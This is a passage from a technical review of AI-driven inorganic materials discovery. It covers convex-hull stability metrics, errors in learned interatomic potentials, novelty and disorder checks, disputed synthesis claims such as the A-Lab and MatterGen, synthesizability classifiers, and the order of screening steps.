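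In the Matbench Discovery benchmark, the model predicts the candidate's energy, and DFT supplies the energies of all competing compounds. The benchmark's *Crystal Stability Prediction Metrics* explains that the error in the hull distance therefore equals the error in the formation energy, so a model's systematic errors do not cancel.

In the earlier example, suppose that a model places every compound of A and B 0.06 eV too high. A₃B then lies 0.01 eV above the DFT hull and looks unstable. If the model also supplies the energy of AB, −0.44, the line from A to AB passes through −0.22 at A₃B's composition, and A₃B at −0.24 is correctly on the hull. Betala and colleagues prefer to use the model's own hull when scoring crystal generators. For each potential in LeMat-GenBench, they build a separate hull from its own energies for the crystals in LeMat-Bulk, because they found that mixing a potential's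 energies with DFT energies made the stability predictions less accurate. The fixed DFT hull suits a model that selects candidates for DFT calculations, and the model's own hull suits one that replaces DFT.

Errors that differ between competing compounds do not cancel on either hull. Amirian, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *FP-DeErr*, tested eleven universal potentials on mixtures of selenides and tellurides that are candidates for computer memory. In some of these systems, the two main competing structures differ by less than 0.01 eV per atom. The researchers built a hull from each potential's energies and checked whether the hull's lowest point matched DFT's, once using structures relaxed with the potential and once using structures relaxed with DFT.

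| Model | Average error, own relaxation (eV per atom) | Correct lowest point | Average error, DFT structures (eV per atom) | Correct lowest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 0.052 | 45.5% | 0.010 | 50.0% |
| DPA4 | 0.084 | 45.5% | 0.045 | 54.5% |
| MACE | 0.053 | 40.9% | 0.015 | 40.9% |
| M3GNet | 0.049 | 22.7% | 0.033 | 22.7% |
| CHGNet | 0.242 | 18.2% | 0.246 | 22.7% |

When the eleven potentials relaxed the structures themselves, each found the correct lowest point in fewer than half of the systems. M3GNet had the lowest average error in that test but was right only half as often as GRACE. On the DFT structures, CHGNet did as well as M3GNet despite an average error seven times larger, probably because most of its error was a shift common to all the structures. These materials are unusually hard because their atoms can occupy the same sites in many arrangements with almost equal energies,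 so an F1 of 0.93 on Matbench Discovery does not imply similar accuracy on them.

### Softening and other one-sided errors

Deng, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning*, found that predictions from M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0 were mostly too low for atoms away from their resting positions, whereas random errors would be too high about as often as too low. All three models underestimated most of the energies needed to create surfaces and point defects. They also underestimated the barriers that magnesium ions must cross to move through a crystal, with average errors between 0.30 and 0.49 eV.

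To measure the effect, the researchers simulated 1,000 compounds at 1,000 K and took ten high-energy arrangements of each. They plotted the predicted forces against the DFT forces and fitted a straight line. A slope of 1 means no systematic error, and a slope below 1 means that the predicted energy surface is too soft. Each of the three models had a slope below 1 for more than 90% of the compounds.

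Deng and colleagues attribute the error to training data that lie mostly near equilibrium. Because the error is systematic, one additional DFT calculation for a material removed much of it.

Softening can also distort predictions of stability. In mixed crystals of calcium oxide and magnesium oxide, all three potentials underestimated the mixing energy, which would make the oxides appear to dissolve in each other at too low a temperature. Riebesell and colleagues found a related bias in the models they tested, all of which predicted too many stable crystals. They suspect the cause is the unusually high proportion of stable materials in the Materials Project. Judging by the scores on the November 2026 leaderboard, MACE-MP-0 predicts 38% too many stable crystals and DPA-4.1-Max-OAM-PFT only 1% too many. This fits Riebesell and colleagues' expectation that training on more high-energy structures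 would reduce the bias.

Newer models still show some softening, although it had almost disappeared in the largest NequIP model. *Understanding compression-extension error asymmetry in universal machine-learning interatomic potentials* (Du, Lv and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven potentials with DFT on more than 3,000 crystals. At a strain of 10%, every model had larger force errors under compression than under extension, typically two to three times larger. Much of this difference arises because the forces themselves are larger under compression. The study measures the size of the errors but not their sign, so it cannot show whether the predicted forces are too weak, as they would be with softening.

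Another bias works in the opposite direction and can make compounds with bonds between oxygen and certain transition metals appear less stable than they are. For these metals, the Materials Project adds a correction known as Hubbard U to its DFT calculations, but only if the material contains oxygen or fluorine. A model trained on both corrected and uncorrected calculations has to fit two incompatible energy surfaces, and it tends to make the bonds between these metals and oxygen too weak.

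### What the DFT hull leaves out

The DFT hull also contains errors, some of which come from the functional. Errors in PBE partly cancel between similar compounds but cancel less well between, say, an oxide and oxygen gas, so databases add fitted corrections. Karmush and colleagues applied the Materials Project's corrections to their own energies, both to adjust compounds of elements such as oxygen and to combine calculations with and without the U term. The relaxed structures contain errors too, and *Assessing the Reliability of Foundational Machine Learning Potentials* (2026) points out that PBE geometries differ from measured ones.

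The hull can also be missing competing compounds. Of the roughly 33,000 WBM crystals on or below the Materials Project hull, only about 20,000 remain on the hull when it also includes the other WBM crystals, so about two in five of the crystals the benchmark counts as stable are unstable against others in the same test. Riebesell and colleagues accept this because a real search can also only compare against compounds known at the time, and because updating the hull with each discovery would keep changing the scores.

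The hull describes materials at absolute zero, but at higher temperatures entropy favours disorder. A compound that DFT models with its elements in a repeating pattern may in reality have them scattered at random over the same sites. If calcium and magnesium share the metal sites of an oxide equally and at random, entropy lowers the free energy at 1,000 K by about 0.03 eV per atom, nearly twice the average error of the best model on the leaderboard.

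Magnetism adds another uncertainty because high-throughput DFT calculations usually cover only one arrangement of the atoms' magnetic moments, often with all of them parallel, and another arrangement may have a lower energy. Most learned potentials do not represent magnetic moments, although CHGNet and a few others are trained on them.

The standard hull assumes zero pressure. Pressure favours denser structures by an energy equal to the pressure times the difference in volume, which is 0.006 eV per cubic ångström at one gigapascal.

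### Metastable compounds

Diamond is a well-known example of a material above the hull. At room temperature and ordinary pressure, its free energy is about 0.03 eV per atom higher than that of graphite. But turning it into graphite requires breaking strong bonds throughout the crystal, and the energy barrier is too high for this to happen on any practical timescale. Each carbon atom takes up about 3 Å³ less in diamond than in graphite, so diamond becomes the more stable form at pressures above about 1.5 gigapascals. It can form under such pressure and survive after the pressure is released.

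DFT surveys of known inorganic crystals have put roughly half above the hull. The LeMat-GenBench results of Betala and colleagues suggest a much higher share, which is probably misleading. Among experimentally known crystals from the MP-20 set, 2.2% were on the hull and 63.2% were up to 0.1 eV per atom above it. The remaining third were higher still or had failed the validity test. However, in a set of crystals that earlier DFT calculations had placed exactly on a hull, the benchmark rated only 7.5% as stable and put another 78.9% within 0.1 eV per atom. Its hull includes many more competitors, and small errors in the potentials can lift a crystal off the hull. The 0.1 eV limit is less sensitive to such errors.

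That limit is only a convention. Betala and colleagues note that a structure within 0.1 eV of the hull may have imaginary phonon modes, in which case it is not truly metastable. The limit is also more than three times the energy difference between diamond and graphite.

### How often predicted stability survives a DFT check

On Matbench Discovery, which tests models on crystals made by swapping elements, 93% of the crystals that the leading model predicts to be stable are stable in DFT. Generators can produce less familiar crystals, and researchers often tune the generators to score well with an interatomic potential, so their results need a separate check.

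Prakash, Höllmer and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator*, trained a generator with rewards for crystals that the potential UMA placed close to the hull. The share of its output that was new, distinct and no more than 0.1 eV per atom above the hull rose from 13.4% to 45.5%, as calculated with three potentials. The researchers then used DFT to check some of the crystals from their experiments. Where the hull had at least 12 nearby competitors, DFT confirmed 63 of 67 predictions, and its hull distances differed from UMA's by 0.016 eV on average. For the final version of the generator, DFT confirmed 20 of 22. This test is easier than the one on Matbench Discovery, because a crystal can pass at up to 0.1 eV above the hull.

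The high rate also depends on safeguards that Prakash and colleagues added after earlier rewards had failed. When the reward had no upper limit, training drove the generator towards a narrow group of lithium–oxygen compounds that UMA wrongly placed far below the hull. With a limit, it moved towards combinations of elements with few known competitors, where almost any structure lies near the hull. Once the researchers stopped rewarding those, the generator produced known elements with their atoms arranged in new ways, such as an unusual structure of magnesium. These made up 53.5% of that version's apparent discoveries, and all of them passed the benchmark.

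DFT calculations could not determine whether 21 other crystals, whose hulls had few competing compounds, were stable. The DFT energies agreed with UMA's, but both hulls were missing the same compounds. Crystals with so few competitors make up 23.5% of the final generator's successes. Without them, its success rate falls from 45.5% to about 35%.

The choice of hull also explains much of the disagreement between published success rates. *SinAE* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 15.8% of its generator's crystals are stable, compared with 15.4% for ADiT, an earlier generator. Betala and colleagues found 0.1% for ADiT, using a hull with far more competitors and without relaxing the crystals first. Ren and colleagues also scored 100 of the crystals their model had trained on, and only 18 counted as stable. A generator that matches its training data should therefore produce roughly that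 share of stable crystals, and a much higher share would be a reason to check the hull. Prakash and colleagues recommend reporting the number of competitors behind every stability claim. If a promising crystal has too few, researchers can calculate the missing compounds with DFT before relying on the result.

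## Whether a predicted compound is new and can be made

A predicted crystal on the convex hull may already be known, or may be impossible to make with any available reaction. Researchers check for known compounds by comparing each predicted structure with those in a database. Judging whether a compound can be made is harder because databases record successful syntheses but very few failed attempts.

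### Matching two crystals

A program cannot identify matching crystals simply by comparing coordinates, because two correct descriptions of one crystal can use different cells, origins and orientations, and generated structures are often not fully relaxed. Most developers use StructureMatcher, a tool in the Python package pymatgen. It takes two structures with the same composition, reduces each to its smallest repeating cell, scales them to the same volume and tries to overlay them. The structures match if the remaining differences fall within three tolerances. *CrystalDiT* (2025) gives the defaults as 0.2 for the cell edges, 0.3 for the atomic positions and 5° for the cell angles. The edge tolerance is a fraction of the edge length, and the position tolerance is a fraction of the average spacing between atoms. In magnesium oxide the position tolerance is about 0.6 Å, or 30% of a bond length.

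A generated crystal counts as new if it matches nothing in a reference set, and as unique if it matches no other generated crystal.

Wide tolerances allow for imperfect generated structures but can treat different crystals as the same. *All that structure matches does not glitter* (2025) considers them unsuitable for finding duplicates in Carbon-24, a benchmark set of carbon crystals. It uses limits of 0.002 for the edges, 0.025 for the positions and 0.4° for the angles, which are 12 to 100 times tighter than the defaults.

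*SWORD* (Huang, Nong and colleagues, 2026) compared several matching methods on 200 crystals. StructureMatcher always recognized a crystal after it had been shifted, stretched evenly or transformed by a symmetry operation. It did much worse with unrelaxed structures. In 1,000 DFT relaxations, it matched few of the early structures to their own final state and improved only near the end. A known compound that a generator outputs in a distorted form can therefore count as new until someone relaxes it. The researchers' own method gives each crystal a text label built from its symmetry and the elements on each kind of site. The labels matched well throughout the relaxations, though this test favoured them because the relaxations preserved symmetry.

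The share of crystals that count as new also depends on the reference set. Betala and colleagues found that 83.1% of MatterGen's crystals were new compared with MP-20, but only 70.5% compared with the 5 million structures of LeMat-Bulk. As a control, they scored crystals that experimenters had already made, and 3.7% of those counted as new. They also scored charge-balanced crystals assembled at random. Of these, 94.5% were new but almost none were stable, so a generator can score highly on novelty without being able to find stable compounds. *Inverse Materials Design via Joint Generation of Crystal Structures* (Okuda, Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) reports results for a generator built on MatterGen's design. Of the 1,024 crystals it generated, 68.1% were unique and new, 27.7% were also stable, and 14.0% met all these criteria and passed a test of composition.

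A dataset can also list a known compound under an unexpected description. *New Crystal Structures Hide in Plain Sight* (2026) reports a search of the dataset MPTS-52 for GdNiSn₄ and LuNiSn₄, two compounds with experimental structures. One entry matched at the default tolerances, but it was listed in a different space-group setting, so a search by space group alone would have missed it.

Other known compounds are missing from open reference sets because the ICSD requires a licence. *CrystalGRW* (2025) compares its crystals with 845,995 calculated structures. MatterGen's developers also included 117,700 disordered ICSD structures in their reference set.

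### Atoms that share a site

In a disordered crystal, different elements occupy the same kind of site at random. Sodium chloride and potassium chloride, for example, mix to form Na₁₋ₓKₓCl, in which x can take any value from 0 to 1. When x is 0.3, crystallographers describe each metal site as 70% sodium and 30% potassium.

A DFT calculation needs a definite atom at each position, so researchers model a disordered compound as an ordered version in a larger cell. Two elements can share eight metal sites equally in 70 ways, although symmetry makes some of them identical. Each distinct arrangement can enter a database as a separate compound. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that the Materials Project contains no disordered compounds. A program that compares a prediction only with ordered structures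 can therefore classify an ordered version of a known disordered compound as new.

High temperature favours the disordered form, as in the mixed calcium–magnesium oxide. In TaCr₂O₆, which MatterGen's developers tried to make, random mixing of tantalum and chromium would lower the free energy by about 0.027 eV per atom at 1,500 K.

Because the label devised by Huang and colleagues records which elements share a site, it also works for disordered crystals. They applied it to 214,637 entries in the ICSD and found that 49.9% were disordered and 46.2% repeated a label already present. A repeated label does not always mean the same material. In the mineral series Mg₂₋ₓFeₓSiO₄, 145 entries share one label but contain different proportions of magnesium and iron. To separate such entries, the researchers measure how evenly K species share a site:

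S = −(1/ln K) Σ P_j ln P_j,

where P_j is the fraction of the site that species j occupies. A 75:25 mixture scores 0.81 and an even mixture scores 1. They then average over the disordered sites, counting each site as many times as it occurs in the cell. With six positions mixed 75:25 and three mixed evenly, the average is 0.87. Two entries with slightly different averages have different compositions, but a chemist still has to decide whether that makes them different materials.

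### What an X-ray pattern can show

To find out what a furnace has produced, chemists usually grind the product to a powder and measure how it scatters X-rays. Evenly spaced planes of atoms reflect strongly at angles given by Bragg's law,

λ = 2d sin θ,

where λ is the wavelength, d is the distance between the planes and 2θ is the angle through which the beam turns. The positions of the peaks therefore give the size and shape of the cell. The heights of the peaks depend on which atoms sit where, because an atom scatters X-rays roughly in proportion to its number of electrons.

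An X-ray diffraction pattern can show whether the metals in Mg₃NiO₄ are ordered. The Materials Project lists a crystal in which magnesium and nickel occupy separate sites in a cubic cell about 4.2 Å wide. With copper X-rays (λ = 1.54 Å), planes 4.2 Å apart would give a peak at 21.1°. Other planes lie halfway between these, and their reflections are exactly out of step with those of the first set. If the metals are mixed at random, all the planes are the same on average, so the reflections cancel and there is no peak. If the metals are ordered, only every other plane contains nickel, so the reflections cancel only partly. The height of the peak then depends on the square of the difference in electrons between the two metals (nickel has 16 more than magnesium).

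Tin and antimony differ by only one electron. Other things being equal, a peak of this kind would be about 256 times weaker, and noise could easily hide it. Neutrons can sometimes distinguish such elements because their scattering does not depend on the number of electrons.

Chemists usually compare the whole pattern with a proposed structure by Rietveld refinement. A program calculates the pattern that the structure would produce. It then adjusts the cell, the atomic positions, the vibrations of the atoms, the share of each element on each site, the peak shapes, the background and the amount of each compound until the calculated pattern is as close as possible to the measured one. A common measure of the remaining mismatch is

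R_wp = √[ Σ w(y_measured − y_calculated)² / Σ w y_measured² ],

where y is the intensity at each angle and w gives more weight to the more precise points. Another measure, χ², compares the mismatch with the expected noise and is ideally 1.

A good fit does not prove that the structure is right, because a mixture of known compounds may fit equally well. A structure with low symmetry also has more adjustable parameters, which improve the fit even if the structure is wrong. Leeman and colleagues therefore recommend also fitting the known compounds that could form from the same ingredients, including unreacted starting materials, and preferring them if they explain the pattern. Measuring the chemical composition helps, but in an impure powder it gives an average that may not match any compound present.

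### GNoME's 2.2 million crystals

In November 2023 Google DeepMind published predictions from GNoME, a system that proposes crystals and checks them with DFT. The Financial Times, quoted in Human Progress' *Google DeepMind researchers use AI tool to find 2mn new materials*, reported 2.2 million new crystal structures, more than 45 times the number found in the history of science. One Giant Leap's *AI and the new materials boom* reports that roughly 380,000 of them are particularly stable.

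The ratio of 45 depends on what counts as a known material. It implies a baseline of about 48,000 known materials, but Huang and colleagues counted 127,056 ICSD entries after removing duplicates and keeping each different mixing ratio. With their count as the baseline, the ratio would be about 17.

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, the solid-state chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) examined the GNoME list and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once novel, credible and useful. Leeman and colleagues looked at a small part of the GNoME database and found ordered versions of known disordered compounds. An accurate DFT energy does not rule out this problem, since the ordered version of a known disordered compound can lie on the convex hull.

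GNoME's training crystals contained up to four elements, according to Axios' *An AI boost for developing new materials* (2023), but the system also predicted compounds of five and six. Google DeepMind's researchers presented this as evidence that the system could generalize. The additional elements may also have made disorder a bigger problem, because a crystal with more metals is more likely to contain two that are similar enough to share a site.

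*From prediction to realization* reports that chemists had made several hundred of the millions of structures that AI has identified as stable. That would be less than 0.3% even of GNoME's 380,000 predictions, but it doesn't measure how often attempts to make them succeed, because nobody has tried to make most of the others.

### The A-Lab's compounds

The A-Lab in Berkeley tested predictions by trying to make the compounds. Robots mixed powders, heated them and measured X-ray patterns, while machine-learning models chose the recipes and identified the products. Chemistry World reports that the lab ran 21 experiments a day for 17 days and produced 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted, according to its developers.

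Leeman and colleagues reanalysed the published patterns and found at least one of four kinds of error in 35 of the 36 samples that the developers had classed as full successes. Some samples had several. Two of the 36 had been made with human help.

| Error | Samples affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| Fit too poor to identify the product | 18 |
| Structure used for the fit differs from the predicted one | 8 |
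| No evidence of the predicted order, and a known disordered version exists | 24 |
| Compound already reported | 3 |

Mg₃NiO₄ was one of the 36. Its pattern had no peak at 21.1°, so the metals were not ordered as predicted. The width of the cell also suggested a random mixture. The cell is 4.214 Å wide in magnesium oxide and 4.172 Å wide in nickel oxide. By Vegard's law, the width for a mixture lies between these values in proportion to its composition. The powder's 4.203 Å corresponds to 26% nickel, close to the 25% in the formula. The A-Lab had therefore combined the elements in the right proportions, but its product belonged to a series of oxides that chemists had studied for years.

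The evidence for order was weaker still in five compounds of lead and antimony. Chemists had reported disordered versions in the 1980s, and the calculated patterns of the ordered and disordered versions of the tin compound are almost identical. Leeman and colleagues fitted the A-Lab's pattern with the known disordered compound and some tin dioxide. For Ba₂ZrSnO₆, they fitted the pattern with two starting materials and two known compounds. Only 21% of the powder by weight was the disordered version of the target, below the A-Lab's 50% threshold for success. Their fits are also limited because they had to reconstruct the data from published graphs and did not know the instrument's settings.

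Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, who developed the A-Lab, have since corrected their paper. In *Author Correction*, they say that "novel" meant new to the prediction platform and not necessarily new to science. They reanalysed the patterns by hand, confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes and classed the other four as inconclusive. They also removed a compound that had been in the training data, and changed "novel materials" to "inorganic materials" in the paper's original title, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*.

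The corrected version of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) counts a synthesis as successful if it produces either an ordered or a partly disordered version of the target. By this standard, Mg₃NiO₄ is a success because the powder has the right composition and underlying structure, but it is not a discovery because the disordered version was already known. The correction gives up the claim of novelty but still reports that the A-Lab made 36 of 57 targets, or 63%.

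The developers and their critics still partly disagree about which compounds the samples contain. Szymanski and colleagues say they could fit the diffraction patterns of all 36 successes satisfactorily only by including the target. Leeman and colleagues fitted several of the patterns with known compounds alone. Both claims can be true where the known compound is the disordered version of the target, but not where the critics identified an unrelated compound. The critics also examined a different set of 36 samples, because a product did not have to be high-purity to count as a confirmed success.

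### MatterGen's tantalum chromium oxide

In January 2025 the developers of MatterGen at Microsoft reported that they had made TaCr₂O₆, a compound the model had predicted. The powder had the structure of rutile, a common form of titanium dioxide, but it was disordered, with tantalum and chromium sharing the metal sites to give the formula Ta₁⸝₃Cr₂⸝₃O₂. The predicted crystal consists of three rutile cells stacked together, with the metals in a fixed order.

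Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, argues that this material was already known. Chemists reported Ta₁⸝₂Cr₁⸝₂O₂ in 1971 and solved its structure in 1972, and MatterGen's reference set contains it. The unit cells of the predicted and known compounds differ by 0.03% in one direction and 0.6% in the other. Rotating one cell by a quarter-turn makes the oxygen positions, which otherwise look different, match to within measurement error.

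Juelsholt attributes the missed match to this difference in how the cell is described. This is doubtful, because StructureMatcher passed every test with symmetry operations in the comparison by Huang and colleagues. A difference in composition may explain the missed match better. The known compound has one chromium atom per tantalum atom and the predicted compound has two, and the standard matcher compares only structures with the same composition.

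Juelsholt also refitted the developers' X-ray data. His fit had a χ² of 1.5, compared with 3.6 for theirs, and gave a composition of Ta₀.₄₃Cr₀.₅₇O₂ with 10% chromium oxide by weight as an impurity, compared with the 2% the developers had found. In their fit the atoms did not vibrate at all, which is physically impossible. Vibration weakens the peaks and tantalum strengthens them, so an error in one can distort the estimate of the other.

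The impurity can be used to check both fits. If the starting powders contained two chromium atoms per tantalum atom, as the target formula requires, any chromium left over as chromium oxide is missing from the main compound. With 10% chromium oxide, tantalum must occupy about 40% of the metal sites, and with 2% it must occupy about 34%. Each fit is roughly consistent with its own impurity level, so an independent measurement of the chromium oxide would help to decide between them. Juelsholt acknowledges that his composition could be wrong, because his fit needed a correction for an instrument that the developers had not described. When he fixed the vibrations at a low but possible value, the tantalum share was 41%.

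He accepts that nobody had reported the composition Ta₁⸝₃Cr₂⸝₃O₂, but argues that a new composition in a known series is a discovery only if it is useful in itself. The developers measured a bulk modulus of 169 GPa for the new composition, compared with 181 GPa for the known compound. He takes this to mean that the known compound is harder, although bulk modulus and hardness are different properties.

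This case concerns a single compound. Among MatterGen's other published predictions, the only ones Juelsholt could identify as known were some iron-containing oxides, which the developers had already acknowledged were probably ordered versions of disordered crystals. One of them, Mn₅Fe₃O₈, differs from a randomly mixed rock-salt structure only in the order of its metals and in the length of one cell edge, which differs by less than 2%.

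### Predicting disorder

Researchers can check for likely disorder before making a compound. One simple method is to replace elements that could share a site with a single symbol and run the matching program again. When magnesium and nickel are treated as one element, the ordered Mg₃NiO₄ reduces to the ordinary rock salt structure. Researchers must judge which elements can replace each other, and the method will flag some crystals that are in fact ordered.

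*Learning Crystallographic Disorder* (Jakob, Walsh and colleagues, 2025) uses machine learning to predict disorder. The Fritz Haber Institute's *New International Study Uncovers Major Limitations in AI-Driven Materials Discovery* reports that in one dataset over 80% of the materials predicted by simulation showed signs of disorder. This is well above the 49.9% that Huang and colleagues found among experimental entries, which fits the idea that computational searches tend to find ordered versions of mixtures. But the 80% is itself a prediction, and experiments on a sample of the flagged compounds would show how reliable it is.

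A disordered compound may still be worth making, since disorder can improve properties such as ionic conductivity. But the band gap or stiffness calculated for the ordered version may not apply to it, so the earlier checks would need repeating on a disordered model.

### Classifiers without confirmed failures

Energy above hull is a limited guide to whether chemists can make a compound. Szymanski and colleagues saw no clear correlation between a target's decomposition energy and whether the A-Lab succeeded in making it. But all 57 targets were on or very near the hull, so the result does not rule out a correlation for candidates much further away.

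Developers train synthesizability classifiers using compounds that have already been made, such as those in the ICSD, as positive examples. They have no reliable negative examples, because chemists seldom publish failures and a compound that nobody has made may be one that nobody has tried to make. Developers therefore often use positive-unlabelled learning. They temporarily treat a random sample of unmade compounds as negative, train a classifier and score the unmade compounds left out of the sample. They repeat this many times and average the scores.

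Such a classifier's recall, the share of known compounds that it accepts, is easy to measure. But a program that accepts everything has a recall of 100%. The precision, the share of accepted candidates that chemists could make, is

precision = rπ/q,

where r is the recall, q is the share of all candidates that the classifier accepts and π is the share that chemists could make. Nobody knows π. Suppose that a classifier accepts 90% of known compounds and 30% of candidates. If chemists could make 10% of the candidates, its precision is 30%, and if they could make 25%, its precision is 75%.

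Developers can still compare two classifiers on the same candidates. Precision multiplied by recall is r²π/q, and π is the same for both, so the classifier with the larger r²/q has the larger product. This ratio is 2.7 for the classifier above and 1.5 for one that accepts 95% of known compounds and 60% of candidates, even though the second has higher recall. The formula assumes that known compounds are typical of all the compounds chemists could make, which is doubtful because chemists have concentrated on certain families.

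Some developers choose a fixed set of assumed negatives, compounds they treat as impossible to make, and report an ordinary accuracy. For example, a classifier might match the assigned labels for 98% of 1,000 known compounds and 98% of 1,000 assumed negatives. If chemists could make 200 of those negatives and the classifier rejected them all, its true accuracy would be 88%. When an earlier model chose the negatives, a high accuracy may mostly show that the two models agree.

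Developers also fine-tune language models for this task. They write each crystal as text, giving its formula, cell and atomic positions, and train the model to answer whether chemists can make it. The same problem with negatives applies. The text used to train the model before fine-tuning may also describe well-known compounds, so a correct answer may come from memory. A fairer test is to train the model only on text from before a certain date, then ask it about compounds first made later. Even then, a compound that nobody has made may still be possible to make.

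Laboratory failures are better evidence, but they depend on the synthesis method. After the A-Lab failed to make Mg₃NiO₄ and Y₃Ga₃In₂O₁₂, Szymanski and colleagues reground the powders by hand, heated them to higher temperatures and obtained both compounds. A classifier trained on the A-Lab's original results would have learned to label both as impossible to make.

### Predicting the reaction

A synthesizability classifier does not show how to make a compound, and the choice of ingredients matters greatly. Only 30% of the 353 recipes that the A-Lab tried produced their targets. Of the 36 targets it made, 30 came from recipes that models had proposed by analogy with published syntheses. These recipes worked more often when the published compound closely resembled the target.

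Reaction-route models use energies to explain why some recipes work and others fail. Powders tend to react two at a time, and an early reaction can release so much energy that little remains to form the target. In the A-Lab's attempts to make CaFe₂P₂O₉, the ingredients first formed FePO₄ and Ca₃(PO₄)₂, which could release only 0.008 eV per atom by turning into the target. An algorithm found a route through CaFe₃P₃O₁₃, which left 0.077 eV per atom to form the target and raised the yield by about 70%. Slow reactions were the main cause of failure, affecting 11 of the 17 targets that the A-Lab did not make. Each of those 11 had a step that released less than 0.05 eV per atom.

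These calculations share the errors of the DFT hull. Every attempt to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆ produced LaMnO₃ instead, a compound that chemists make routinely but that DFT places 0.12 eV per atom above the hull. If the energy of LaMnO₃ were corrected, La₅Mn₅O₁₆ would no longer be predicted to be stable, which would be enough to explain why the attempts failed.

Energies alone also cannot show how fast atoms move through a solid. *AI model predicts how certain solid materials form in minutes* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a model, announced by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in August 2026, that combines stability data with machine-learned estimates of this movement. The user enters the starting materials, their amounts, the surrounding gas and the heating schedule. Within minutes, the model predicts which compounds form as the mixture heats up, including temporary ones and the impurities left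 at the end.

The model's predictions closely matched four published experiments on compounds of barium, titanium and oxygen. That is a small test, and the machine-learned part was trained only on this family of materials, though the researchers plan to collect data on others. The model also needs a proposed recipe to start from, so a chemist or another program must first choose the ingredients.

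## The order of checks before an experiment

A laboratory can try to make only a small fraction of the crystals that models propose, so researchers apply the checks in sequence, running each one only on the candidates that passed the previous one. The order hardly changes which candidates survive, but it greatly affects computing time.

### The sequence and its costs

The sequence usually starts with checks that need no energy calculation, such as charge balance, minimum distances between atoms and a search for duplicates. A learned potential that has passed the physics tests is then used to relax the remaining structures and estimate their energies above the convex hull. Researchers repeat both steps with DFT for the structures that still look stable. They then calculate the vibrations and the target property, and after that find a synthesis route. A chemist reviews the final list before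 the laboratory starts work.

*Thermodynamics-Informed Machine Learning for Energy Materials Discovery* (2026) calls this a funnel. It cites a search of hypothetical perovskites in which DFT was run only on the compounds that a model had picked out as near the hull. This cut the computing about tenfold, and the search still found nearly all the relevant compounds.

Han, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerated Discovery of Ultralow-Thermal-Conductivity Crystals*, timed each stage of a search through 1,953,259 crystals for poor conductors of heat. A property predictor narrowed the set to 656,693 crystals. Limits on cell size, band gap, magnetism, energy above hull and expected computing time then reduced it to 4,520, which went on to the learned potential GRACE. The totals below are calculated from the average times.

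| Method | Time per crystal | Crystals calculated | Total time | Time for all 1.95 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property predictor | 3.62 milliseconds | 1,953,259 | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Learned potential (vibrations and conductivity) | 15.9 minutes | 4,520 | 50 days | 59 years |
| DFT (vibrations and conductivity) | 24.4 hours | 73 | 74 days | 5,400 years |

The last two totals are rough, because the average times come from the 58 crystals that reached the end and the methods ran on different hardware. Of the 73 DFT conductivity calculations, 59 finished, and 58 of those crystals had the low conductivity the researchers wanted. The search ended with these calculations and did not include synthesis.

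A simple rule gives the cheapest order. Suppose that check A takes time a and passes a share p of the candidates, while check B takes time b and passes a share q. Running A first takes a + pb per candidate, and running B first takes b + qa. A should go first if

a/(1 − p) < b/(1 − q),

which means that A takes less time for each candidate it rejects. A one-second rule that rejects only 10% of candidates takes 10 seconds per rejection, while a 16-minute calculation that rejects half takes 32 minutes, so even a weak rule should come first if it is fast. The formula assumes that the two checks reject candidates independently. Some steps also have a fixed order, since a phonon calculation means little before the structure has relaxed.

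### A search that ended with two superconductors

In *Developing a Complete AI-Accelerated Workflow for Superconductor Discovery*, Gibson, Hire and colleagues (2025) searched for metals that superconduct above 5 kelvin and carried the search through to the laboratory. They generated about 1.22 million crystals by swapping elements in known metals. They first relaxed all of these with the universal potential M3GNet, because property predictors make large errors on unrelaxed structures.

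| Check | Method | Crystals left |
|---|---|---|
| Metal | Property predictor | 974,000 |
| Negative formation energy | Property predictor | 822,000 |
| Critical temperature above 5 K | Property predictor | 15,000 |
| Energy above hull within 0.1 or 0.2 eV per atom | M3GNet | 5,600 |
| The same limit on energy above hull | DFT | 1,300 |
| No imaginary phonons | DFT on a coarse grid | 680 |
| Critical temperature above 5 K | Second predictor, which also uses the phonons | 390 |
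| Critical temperature above 5 K | DFT | 204 |

The steps that narrowed the candidates to 5,600 crystals took seconds per material and needed no DFT. The prediction of the target property came before the hull comparison, the reverse of the usual order, and rejected 98% of the crystals that reached it. A parallel search of 85,700 metals already in databases gave another 537 candidates, for a total of 741. The last calculation, which needed the most computation, ran on 866 materials, and 86% of them passed.

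The researchers looked for a high critical temperature, a low energy above hull and a parent compound already known to superconduct, and chose to make Be₂Hf₂Nb and Be₂HfNb₂. DFT had predicted critical temperatures of 14.9 and 7.5 K, and a finer calculation adjusted to the parent compound lowered these to 9.3 and 5.1 K. The measured values were 3.18 and 4.24 K. Both compounds superconduct, but neither reaches the 5 K the search required, so the 86% measures agreement with DFT, not experiment. The X-ray pattern of Be₂Hf₂Nb also showed hafnium spread over two kinds of site instead of the predicted order.

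### Recipes and expert review

Prein, O'Leary and colleagues (2025), in *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery*, scored 4.4 million calculated crystals with a synthesizability classifier and kept about 15,000 with the highest scores that contained no platinum-group metals. Removing non-oxides and toxic compounds left about 500. They then used a language model with web search to judge whether chemists had probably made each one before. An expert cut the list to 80 by removing formulas such as BaTe₂O, whose oxidation states would not survive in a furnace containing oxygen, and formulas so common that chemists had probably explored them already.

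One model ranked possible starting materials for the recipes, and another predicted the furnace temperature. Both were trained on published syntheses. The researchers chose 24 targets with similar recipes so that they could heat 12 at a time. Eight samples stuck to their crucibles, and X-ray patterns of the other 16 showed the target in seven. The whole experiment took three days.

Prein and colleagues count only one of the seven targets, a form of Y₂MnFeO₆, as completely new, and it made up 3.3% of its sample. It would have failed the A-Lab's requirement that the target make up at least half of the powder.

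### What a pass is worth

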